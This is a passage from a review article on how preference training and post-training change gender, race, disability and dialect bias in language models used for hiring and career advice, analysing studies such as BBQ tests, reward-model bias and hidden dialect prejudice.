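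Labels can also be wrong. The same researchers checked 3,154 gender-related examples in HH-RLHF, a popular public set of preference pairs, and found gender bias in 293 (about 9 per cent) of the answers labelled as better.

### Does the targeted bias fall?

Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train two sizes of Llama 2 on their GenderAlign pairs. They compared the results with the original models and with versions trained on 45,000 general harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. Evaluators ranked the three versions' answers to 836 held-out questions, giving 3 points to the least biased answer and 1 to the most biased. For the smaller model, people gave the GenderAlign version 2.51 points on average, the harmlessness version 1.91 and the original 1.58. The order was the same for the larger model, and three automated raters agreed with it.

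The held-back questions were of the same kind as the training questions, though. Two tests in other formats gave more mixed results:

| Test | Model size | Before | After GenderAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias score, clear questions | 7B | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| BBQ bias score, clear questions | 13B | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| BBQ bias score, ambiguous questions | 7B | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| BBQ bias score, ambiguous questions | 13B | 2.5 | 1.7 |
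| Link between pronouns and women's share of jobs | 7B | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Link between pronouns and women's share of jobs | 13B | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The large drops for the 7B model mean little, because it answered only 31 per cent of the BBQ questions correctly after training, and guessing among three options would get 33 per cent. The last two rows give the average size of the correlation between the probability a model assigns to female pronouns in sentences about an occupation and the real share of women in that occupation. Of the measures here, these are the closest to career advice, and they hardly changed. Some of the improvement in the rankings may come from better writing. Training a version only on the pairs with an unbiased rejected answer would show how much.

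As noted earlier, stereotypes became roughly 3 to 12 times less common in OpenAI's models after reinforcement learning. Eloundou and colleagues tested four models on 19 tasks, including career advice, cover letters and performance reviews, and stereotype ratings fell in every task. But the training was not limited to bias labels, and the researchers note that other safeguards added after fine-tuning may have contributed to the drop.

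One of their examples suggests that part of the fall may have come from the model simply answering the question, which leaves less room for stereotypes whether or not it was trained to be fair. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini answered "What is 44:4" with something about infants for a user called Melissa and something about chromosomes for one called Anthony. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

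Post-training changed almost nothing on a different measure. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to less stereotyped ones. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The model scored 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because a model can stop writing stereotypes in its answers while still assigning them the same probability in a test sentence. The two results also come from very different models.

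### When ordinary training makes the gap wider

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reported that reinforcement learning can increase bias even while it improves answers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on conversations that never mentioned a person, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO against a public reward model. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender, and both prompts in a pair called for the same answer.

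The model's answers scored higher with the reward model, but it treated the groups less alike. The gap between groups grew in a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. Three automated raters also rated its written answers lower on keeping the same substance, tone and assumed ability across groups, and on not commenting on the person's group unasked. On BBQ, however, the model looked less biased than it had at the start, so a developer who used only that test would have wrongly concluded that its bias had fallen.

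The starting model was unusual. The researchers describe it as even-handed and unhelpful, so the gap had little room to shrink. The raters' agreement beyond chance was also only modest, with an average weighted kappa of 0.26 on these prompts, partly because most answers got nearly full marks.

Their most useful finding is that the reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a White person instead of a Black one. The gap was almost the same when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman. The White prompt got the higher score in 69 per cent of comparisons and the male prompt in 74 per cent.

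This flat preference does no damage in GRPO because it adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt and cancels out, like the 10 points in the payroll example. But the scores also include a bonus for fitting the answer to the group in the prompt, which does not cancel. Answers that the model had written for a White person gained 0.33 points from the White prompt, while answers written for a Black person gained 0.15. The bonus is half the difference, about 0.09. For gender it is about 0.15. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to race and gender even when neither matters.

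Demir and colleagues tried four changes to the training. One pushed the model to predict nearly the same next word for both prompts. The model then did well on multiple-choice tests, but when asked about the role of a "female change management executive", it made gender inclusion a main duty and credited women with stronger empathy. For the male executive, it listed strategy, staff and risk. A better method rewrote each answer for the other group by swapping words such as "he" and "she", scored both sets of answers under the same prompt, and penalised any difference. This method got the highest marks from the raters and lost little quality. All four methods slowed the growth of the yes-or-no gap but did not stop it.

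Other reward models have related faults. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American Language in reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters, and estimates that their training data contained very little text in it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) finds that the scores reward models gave to pictures of people varied with race and gender, in patterns that mirrored real-world demographics. A developer can therefore collect fair labels for career advice and still train against a reward model that learned other preferences from other data.

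### Did post-training reverse the hiring bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain why GPT-3.5 favoured White names and men while later models mostly favour Black names and women, or neither. Their test can't show this because it includes no base models, meaning models before any post-training. Developers also changed the training text and model sizes between releases. GPT-3.5 had also been through reinforcement learning, so post-training could explain the difference only if something about it had changed.

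The best evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. Each model made 70,800 choices between two CVs across 177 occupations. The candidates differed in qualifications, and a block of text on each CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers estimated how much each of these affected the choice.

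The table shows the odds that a model would choose the first candidate over an otherwise equal second one, calculated from the reported changes. Odds of 1 mean no preference.

| Comparison | Base models | After post-training | Growth of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 1.03 | 1.13 | 5.0 times |
| Black over White candidate | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled over non-disabled candidate | 0.97 | 0.92 | 2.5 times |

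Odds of 1.13 mean that the woman would win about 53 of 100 such contests. Post-training clearly made group membership matter more, which strongly supports the general idea that post-training shapes hiring bias. But it amplified a small bias that the base models already had, while Gao and colleagues' account is correct only if post-training reversed a preference for White candidates.

A second problem is that the base models chose almost at random, with qualifications explaining almost none of their decisions. Post-training made the models follow the task, and the weight they put on qualifications also grew, by 3.4 to 4.5 times. Relative to that weight, the advantage for women and Black candidates grew by between a tenth and a half, far less than the fivefold increase in the advantage itself. By the same measure, the penalty for disabled candidates shrank by at least a quarter, although Wang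 and colleagues present it as having got worse. Both descriptions are correct. An employer who uses the finished model will care about the 0.92, but the comparison with qualifications better shows what post-training taught the model about disability.

The test also stated each person's group, while Gao and colleagues indicated it with names. A base model might favour people listed as "Black or African American" on a form and still rate people with distinctively Black names lower.

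*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar result for gender. The study had OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not specify gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The ranking of jobs stayed stereotyped, with secretaries most often women and carpenters least often. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found both more women and persistent stereotypes in GPT-4o, but compared it only with the much older GPT-2 XL.

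The researchers describe a steady rise through the stages, but the margins of error for the three figures overlap so widely that only the first jump is well established. Different prompts may have produced some of that jump. The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it an unfinished first-person description to continue, but asked the later versions directly for a story.

OLMo 3's developers publish its training data, so researchers can look there for a cause. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7 per cent more female than male words in the fine-tuning data, and when the text mentioned one of the 15 occupations, the person was usually a man. A model that simply imitated those counts wouldn't produce more women. Wang and colleagues found that the safety examples in the same data mentioned disability less often than gender or race, especially in conversations that argued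 for a group's equal standing. This fits their results, but with only three groups to compare, the match could easily be a coincidence.

### Labels that all point one way

Arcuschin and colleagues hypothesise that developers might have overcorrected for bias against women, because every gender bias their method detected, across three tasks and six models, favoured women. The mathematics of preference training shows how this could happen.

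Suppose annotators disagree about a pair and choose the first answer three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a weak preference can be worth training on. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of about 11, where β × margin equals ln 3, and it rises beyond that. If every annotator prefers the first answer, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.313 at a margin of 10 to 0.007 at 50, so only the length and settings of the training limit how far the model moves.

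Now suppose annotators flag every answer that steers a woman towards a junior job, but nobody flags the same advice to a man. All the pairs push in one direction, and none penalises the model for going past equal treatment. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) contains a pair that could have this effect. The prompt is about a physicist getting ready for work, the preferred continuation describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the rejected one describes an older white man with glasses. Trained on enough pairs like it, a model could learn that physicists are women. (It could also learn something about their eyesight.)

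*BA-DPO* (2026) shows how strongly preference training can reinforce a detail like this. In an experiment with signed answers, a model trained with ordinary DPO had a probability of 0.963 for a woman and 0.992 for a Black person. A version of DPO that adjusts for bias reduced these probabilities to 0.545 and 0.616, while barely changing the length of the answers or the share of answers with a signature.

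One remedy would be to show annotators the man's answer as often as the woman's, have them flag bad advice to either, and include cases where the answers should differ. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into 1,737 that should get the same answer, 379 that should get different answers, and 466 where either would do. When they trained a model on a mixture of pairs and applied the fairness penalty only to those that should get the same answer, the model kept using gender and race where they mattered, but the gap in its yes-or-no decisions ended as large as under ordinary training.

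Nobody outside the companies knows whether the labels behind commercial models are biased in one direction. Two results also count against overshooting as a simple explanation. Models that favour women when judging CVs still advise women to ask for less pay than men, a gap that a general push in women's favour should have reduced. In the experiment at Meta, differences between groups grew without any fairness labels.

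Arcuschin and colleagues say that a clean test would compare a base model with a post-trained version whose other training data are identical. Wang and colleagues came close to that, but they tested post-training only as a whole. To find out which part matters, researchers could post-train one open base model several times: once with the full data, once without the examples about fairness, and once with those examples mirrored so that each group appears equally often as the one treated badly. To explain the reversal, they would also need to apply a 2023 post-training recipe and a 2026 one to both an old and a new base model, then give all four resulting models the same paired test with names. If the direction of the bias depended on the recipe and not the base model, post-training would be the cause. If it depended on the base model, the cause would be the text that the models first learned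 from.

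## Does training against one bias worsen others?

Training a chatbot to stop steering women towards junior jobs may also change how it treats older and disabled people, because the same network produces the advice for all these groups. Researchers call this bias spillover, and it can be harmful or helpful.

### Training on gender alone

In February 2026, Paraschou and colleagues published the most direct test. They used DPO to train three open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on their 7,694 preference pairs from BBQ's gender questions. They then tested the models on 961 held-out gender questions and on BBQ's questions about other attributes. They counted questions about transgender people separately.

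The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training, for all questions and for the ambiguous ones alone. (In an ambiguous question, the correct answer is always that nobody can tell.)

| Attribute | Mistral, all | Mistral, ambiguous | Llama, all | Llama, ambiguous | Qwen, all | Qwen, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (held out) | 74 → 94 | 89 → 99 | 78 → 94 | 70 → 89 | 94 → 98 | 99 → 100 |
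| Transgender identity | 73 → 87 | 89 → 93 | 72 → 84 | 66 → 70 | 83 → 85 | – |
| Age | 65 → 78 | 75 → 77 | 64 → 72 | 42 → 48 | 80 → 86 | 69 → 78 |
| Disability | 69 → 83 | 77 → 79 | 70 → 72 | 51 → 47 | 89 → 93 | 91 → 95 |
| Nationality | 77 → 89 | 90 → 94 | 80 → 84 | 66 → 69 | 87 → 90 | 90 → 93 |
| Physical appearance | 69 → 75 | 89 → 78 | 63 → 66 | 58 → 43 | 77 → 81 | 88 → 86 |
| Race or ethnicity | 76 → 92 | 89 → 95 | 82 → 89 | 69 → 80 | 93 → 95 | 95 → 96 |
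| Religion | 72 → 84 | 88 → 89 | 75 → 85 | 75 → 77 | 83 → 88 | 87 → 90 |
| Socioeconomic status | 76 → 89 | 87 → 88 | 74 → 78 | 57 → 56 | 90 → 94 | 96 → 97 |
| Sexual orientation | 71 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 80 → 83 | 73 → 68 | 90 → 93 | – |

(The dashes mark two results for which the paper's own tables disagree.)

Across all questions, every attribute improved in every model. The researchers report average gains of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. These averages include the gender questions, including those used in training. Without the gender questions, the gains are 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points, so the training still helped a lot with other attributes.

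But all three models got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Llama also lost 5.6 points on sexual orientation and 4.0 on disability, though neither drop would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 27 comparisons of this kind. Llama's average gain on ambiguous questions outside gender was only 0.3 points.

Llama's answers about physical appearance show how a total can hide this. BBQ has 788 ambiguous and 788 clear questions on the subject. After the gender training, Llama's correct answers fell from 454 to 341 on the ambiguous questions and rose from 530 to 695 on the clear ones, so its total rose from 984 to 1,036. A developer who looked only at the total would see an improvement of 3 percentage points and miss the 113 extra cases in which the model named somebody without evidence.

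Those extra errors may not all reflect prejudice. Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, not BBQ's bias score, so their results don't show whether the models named the stereotyped person more often than the other one. The gains on clear questions suggest that training made the models more likely to name a person in general, which would help when the text identifies the right person and hurt when it doesn't. That would be surprising, because "not answerable" was the preferred answer in half of the training pairs.

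The study can't show that the gender content of the pairs caused these changes, because it didn't compare the models with others trained on the same number of pairs about something neutral. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the question format. BBQ's questions also come from a small number of templates, so a few templates could account for much of a drop.

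### Steering, editing and prompting

Chand and colleagues had looked for spillover more widely in November 2025, using ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, with four methods:

- **Logit steering** finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then subtracts it at one layer.
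- **Activation patching** does the same at the last five layers.
- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype, with examples.
- **BiasEdit** changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally probable.

None of these methods retrains a model on annotators' judgements of its answers, so they give only indirect evidence about training on labels. BiasEdit comes closest because it learns its changes from StereoSet's labelled sentences.

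The researchers tested four debiasing methods on ten models, targeting one of four kinds of bias at a time, for a total of 160 runs. They scored each run on all four kinds of bias using StereoSet's combined score for language and stereotyping. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6 per cent of runs. Of the 480 scores for untargeted biases, 31.5 per cent got significantly worse. The paper does not report what share got better. The three largest falls in stereotyping on an untargeted attribute all came from BiasEdit, but in one of them the language score fell by more than 20 per cent.

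The average harm was modest. Targeting race lowered the combined score for race by 1.70 points and for profession by 3.20. Targeting profession lowered the profession score by nearly the same amount, 3.16. If bias were moving from one group to another, the targeted group should have done better than the others. The similar losses look more like general damage to the model.

Religion had the largest spillovers in both directions, but StereoSet has only 78 suitable items about religion, so a single item moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. More than two thirds of the untargeted scores in *No Free Lunch* did not get significantly worse.

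### Why bias might spread

One proposed mechanism is that a model uses the same internal features for several kinds of bias. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested this in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They had Gemma 2 9B match 41 occupations with races, genders and levels of education. They then used a tool that splits the model's activity into features to find the ones behind its answers, and switched those features off.

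Switching off the features that contributed most to the education answers reduced gender bias by 9.7 per cent and race bias by 9.4 per cent. But education bias rose by 75.5 per cent, because the model then gave "bachelor's degree" for jobs that need more or less than that. Choosing the features by a different method cut education bias by about 31 per cent and gender bias by 4 per cent, but raised race bias by 3 per cent. Switching off features related to race reduced racial stereotyping of engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

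So biases do share features, and changing those features can help one group while harming another. The effect isn't always mutual. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), adjusting a model's "age" neurons also lowered its gender bias score from 10.6 to 9.2, while adjusting "gender" neurons in the part that processes text affected only gender. Neither experiment shows that training on preference pairs acts through the same features.

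Training against one bias may also worsen others because attributes are correlated. A career gap on a CV may be a clue to gender, age or disability, so training a model to treat gaps differently may change how it treats applicants on all three. Paraschou and colleagues cite research on conventional classifiers in which correcting for one attribute reduced fairness for others in 57.5 per cent of cases on average.

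The closest test in a language model comes from medicine. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write reports on chest X-rays, with a penalty whenever its internal activity revealed a patient's race, age or gender. Because patients' ages differed by race and sex in the data, the study also compared groups with the other attributes held fixed, such as young and old patients of the same race and gender. The table shows the remaining gaps in report accuracy, alongside those of LLaVA-Rad, an existing model without the penalty.

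| Training | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (LLaVA-Rad) | 3.59 | 10.38 | 1.17 |
| Race only | 2.98 | 9.06 | 1.41 |
| Age only | 4.12 | 8.17 | 1.61 |
| Gender only | 2.89 | 9.29 | 1.18 |
| All three | 3.26 | 7.33 | 1.08 |

Training on age alone came with wider race and gender gaps. The mix of patients in the test can't explain this, because the comparison held race and gender fixed, but correlations in the training data could still explain it. Training on gender alone narrowed the race gap but not the gender gap. On a second measure of accuracy, age-only training left the race gap almost unchanged and narrowed the gender gap, so the harm depends partly on which accuracy measure is used.

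Correlation between people's attributes is less likely to explain the BBQ results. The questions describe invented people and generally concern one attribute at a time, so any link between gender and appearance would have to come from what the model had already learned.

The remaining possibility is a loss of general ability. Language scores fell in seven of Chand and colleagues' ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. Larger models can lose ability too. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven earlier methods on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters and found that some, including BiasEdit, achieved low bias scores only with much lower accuracy on reasoning tests. A weakened model can also look fair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of CV screening, attributed one apparent absence of bias to an inability to judge candidates against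 the role.

Loss of ability is a poor fit as an explanation for the spillover in Paraschou and colleagues' results, since all three models got better at clear questions. None of these studies has tested whether lost ability causes spillover or only occurs alongside it.

### When the spillover helps

Raj and colleagues also found that training against one bias can reduce others. They trained models on worked examples of how to respond to a stereotype. Given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, for instance, the model learns to recognise the stereotype, explain why it is unfair and replace it with a judgement based on skills and experience. In one test, when they trained Llama 3.1 8B only on gender examples, its bias on other attributes fell by up to 14.8 per cent.

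That seems to contradict the drop on physical appearance in the same model, possibly because Raj and colleagues taught the model a procedure that works for any group, while training on the BBQ pairs only taught it which answer to pick. But the two studies also scored bias differently, and Raj and colleagues' main results don't separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, so the same problem could be there but not visible. Across the whole study, training alone helped only modestly, and most of the improvement came from having the model revise its own answers.

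### Training on several attributes at once

Since training on one attribute can worsen bias on others, one possible remedy is to train on all of them together. In the X-ray study, this narrowed all three gaps on both measures compared with LLaVA-Rad, but race-only and gender-only training each left a smaller race gap.

In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove what different biases have in common. They compared how a model's activity changes from "male CEO" to "female CEO" with how it changes from "male nurse" to "female nurse". If the model represented gender the same way in every job, the two changes would match. They treated the mismatch as stereotype, combined the mismatches for gender, race and age, and removed the shared part.

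Handling the three attributes together reduced the differences between groups in all of them. It also reduced differences by socioeconomic status, which the researchers had left out. In one model, Janus, the average difference in meaning between descriptions of people of different socioeconomic status fell from 0.35 to 0.32 after editing and to 0.28 after fine-tuning. The original Janus described female CEOs as often being mothers who balance work and home, and both altered versions dropped this. The edited version wrote somewhat less natural text. Methods that handled each attribute separately often reduced the differences in one and increased them in another.

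Reinforcement learning may also suit this kind of training better than DPO. *BiasGRPO* (2026) used GRPO to train Phi-2, a model with about 3 billion parameters, against several forms of bias. GRPO reduced these biases more than DPO did, without lowering the model's score on a test of truthfulness.

A model can treat races and genders equally overall but still be unfair to a combination of the two. Suppose a tool recommends 60 per cent of Black women and of White men but 40 per cent of Black men and of White women, and the four groups are the same size. It recommends 50 per cent of each race and each gender, so training against race bias and gender bias separately would not correct the difference. Something similar happened in the experiment with 361,000 invented CVs, where the overall race gap was tiny but Black men received lower scores.

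*HInter* (2025) describes bias involving combinations of attributes as hidden behind the results for single attributes, and notes that finding it takes a lot of testing because there are so many combinations. Two genders, four racial groups and three age bands already make 24 groups. In *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025), one model's unfairness score on a text-analysis task rose from 0.60 for single attributes to 0.80 for combinations of three. Some of that rise may be chance, because the researchers kept groups with as few as two members, and the most extreme result among many tiny groups will usually look bad.

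Some evidence suggests that joint training helps combined groups. Bhosale and colleagues' penalty treats race, age and gender separately, yet it narrowed the gaps between groups such as younger and older Black women. It is unclear whether training on preference pairs also helps combined groups. Paraschou and colleagues tested only BBQ's single-attribute sets, although BBQ also has sets that combine race with gender and race with socioeconomic status, which *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to test for bias involving combined groups.

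### From multiple choice to hiring

These results are a poor guide to what would happen in a hiring tool. A model's bias on multiple-choice questions doesn't even predict the bias in what it writes. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared models' bias scores on ambiguous BBQ questions with the bias in text they wrote about similar situations. In English the two were unrelated, and in Korean the relationship was slightly negative.

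Results also vary by hiring task. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, most of the 18 models treated candidates less equally when they scored and shortlisted them than when they compared two directly. Training against one bias could therefore worsen another in one task but not in the other.

The ambiguous questions are probably more relevant to pay advice, where a model often has to guess, than to CV scoring. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested pay advice.

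Spillover is even harder to predict in larger models. Qwen, the newest and most accurate of Paraschou and colleagues' three models, had the smallest drop on physical appearance, which might mean that better models have less spillover. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are tiny by current standards. Developers of large models also train on a broad mixture of examples, which might prevent the harm caused by training on thousands of pairs about a single subject.

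The closest evidence from hiring is the earlier comparison of ten base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training helped women and Black candidates but slightly hurt disabled candidates. Reducing bias against the first two groups could have worsened bias against the third, but the training covered far more than fairness, and by another measure the penalty for disability shrank.

To test for spillover, a developer could train one copy of a large model on labelled career advice about gender and another on the same number of unrelated pairs, then run paired tests on both for age, disability and race. Without such a test, nobody can predict which groups would lose or by how much. A developer who trains against one bias therefore needs to check the others afterwards and report separate results for cases where the model has to guess.

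## Does bias remain where the labels do not reach?

According to the visibility hypothesis, labels can correct only the bias that somebody notices. Most annotators would object if a model scored a CV lower under the name Lakisha than under the name Emily. Fewer would notice if it rated people lower for writing "she working late" instead of "she is working late". After training on their labels, a model might treat Black names fairly, or even favour them, and still mark people down for their dialect.

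The dialect in that example is African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. (Some researchers call it African American Vernacular English.) Suppose a model recommends applicants with Black names 5 percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants with White names. It also recommends people who write in African American English 20 points less often than people who write in standard American English. Its developers then train it on labels about names. These invented figures show what might happen:

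| | Gap by name | Gap by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −5 | −20 |
| After training, if the labels help with both | 0 | 0 |
| After training, if they leave dialect bias untouched | +2 | −20 |
| After training, if bias moves to dialect | +2 | −30 |

The hypothesis predicts that dialect bias will stay at −20. If both gaps closed, the hypothesis would be wrong, because correcting the name bias would also have corrected the dialect bias. It would also lose its support if the model had favoured Black names from the start, since the labels could not then explain the contrast between names and dialect. A gap of −30 would mean that dialect bias had grown. As with spillover, the developers could attribute the increase to the name labels only after comparing the model with a copy trained on unrelated labels.

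Testing only the finished model can't distinguish these cases. The test might show gaps of +2 and −20, but without the earlier figures nobody would know whether training had changed either gap.

### An early case: word embeddings

Researchers met this problem in word embeddings before chatbots were common. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. A popular measure of gender bias was how much closer a word such as "nurse" was to "she" than to "he", and two well-known methods greatly reduced that difference.

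Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender bias remained after both debiasing methods. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 per cent of the words after one method, down from 99.9 per cent, and for 85.6 per cent after the other, down from 100 per cent. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

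The methods had removed the part of the bias that researchers measured and left most of the rest where it was. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a CV-screening program could learn from such words to favour men even if it never saw a candidate's gender. They didn't test such a program, so their result shows only that the information was still available.

### Dialect and jobs

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models for hidden bias. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English, as well as unmatched tweets in both dialects. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to various adjectives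 and jobs for the writer.

The models linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs with a stronger link to the dialect tended to have lower prestige, although the strength of that link accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) also compares GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. When the prompts asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3's top adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "passionate". When the prompts gave only the dialect, both models' lists included "dirty" and "lazy". On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives' average rating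 for direct questions rose from −0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. For dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So the dialect bias did not change. Hofmann and colleagues write that training on human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. It did, but only because the open stereotypes improved. They also warn that models trained on human feedback have stronger hidden prejudice, but comparing these two models doesn't show this.

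They suggest that the result arises because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. *Rejected Dialects*, described earlier, pointed to a similar shortage in reward models' training data.

Missing labels are probably not the whole explanation, though. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more prejudice about dialect than smaller ones, and only two of the 12 models had been trained on human feedback. Something other than labels must have widened the gap between the two kinds of prejudice in the other ten.

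### Names and dialect in 19 models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, compared the two signals in 19 more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models read short introductions and answered yes-or-no questions about the writer, such as whether the person was hireable. In one introduction, the writer gives a first name, then mentions enjoying quiet moments at home and being fine with routine.

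To test names, Törnberg put different first names into 211 such texts. To test dialect, Törnberg rewrote 15 introductions in African American English, using features of its grammar such as leaving out "is". The table shows the average difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points.

| Question | Black names compared with White names | African American English compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
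| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models were more likely to call people with Black names hireable, although the difference was not significant in any single model. All 19 were less likely to call people hireable if they wrote in African American English, and the difference was significant in 14 of them.

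Törnberg suggests that post-training may have corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. Anyone can swap two names and notice a lower score, but the link between dialect and race is harder to spot. The study can't test this explanation because it includes no models from before post-training. In the earlier comparison of ten base models with their post-trained versions, the base models already slightly favoured candidates listed as Black.

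The results only partly fit the explanation. Arab names gained 7.6 points on hireability, more than twice as much as Black names, and Hispanic names gained nothing, although an auditor can swap all three kinds of name equally easily. Black names also lost 6 points on self-discipline. If annotators' attention explains the pattern, that attention must depend on the question as well as the signal. Annotators may pay more attention to bias when rating who is "hireable" because that sounds more like a test of discrimination than rating who is "self-disciplined". The same guess came up earlier as a reason why models favour women in hiring but not in pay advice.

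The two columns aren't quite comparable either, because changing a name leaves the rest of the text alone, while changing the dialect alters the sentences that "professional tone" describes. An employer could defend a preference for standard English much more easily when hiring a copy-editor than when hiring a warehouse worker. Introductions in casual standard English would have shown how much of the 30-point gap was a reaction to informality. Hofmann and colleagues ran similar checks with noisy text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing couldn't explain the stereotypes they found.

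### Word associations

Other researchers look for implicit bias, meaning stereotyped associations that appear in indirect tasks even though the model answers direct questions neutrally. Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the implicit association test for language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each word.

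In one run, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The bias score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on the bias benchmark BBQ, where it correctly declined to guess in 98 per cent of ambiguous questions. But Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast in seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

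All of Bai and colleagues' models had already been trained on human feedback, so the results don't show the effect of that training. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, which they call alignment. In the direct test, the model rated its agreement with statements such as that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the indirect test, it matched the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with almost none of the direct statements and would make about half of the indirect matches in the stereotyped direction.

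| Test | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: stereotyped answers | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: stereotyped matches | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Here the hidden bias grew, which is more than the visibility hypothesis predicts. But "black" and "white" are also colours. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake in the indirect test, the post-trained model made the stereotyped match only 38.5 per cent of the time. When the prompt indicated that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as with no indication.

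### What happened inside the model

Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model read "black" and "white" as colours, so its safeguards against racism did not activate. They tested this in a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal activity for the two words from the indirect test into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

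In the post-trained model, the copied activity favoured "colour" by 0.188, almost the same as when the original prompt had made clear that the words were colours (0.189). Activity from names favoured "race" by 0.345. In the base model, the copied activity favoured neither answer by much, so post-training seems to have made the model less likely to read an ambiguous "black" as a race.

The researchers then tried to make the model more aware of race, whereas the usual approach is to try to remove a sensitive concept. When they inserted activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" during the indirect test, stereotyped matches fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 431 ambiguous questions with answers that treated the words as races. This reduced stereotyped matches to about 42 per cent and also reduced stereotyped answers in the direct test.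 When the fine-tuning changed every layer, the model failed to give a definite answer in 16.8 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. Changing only the early layers kept this to 3.7 per cent.

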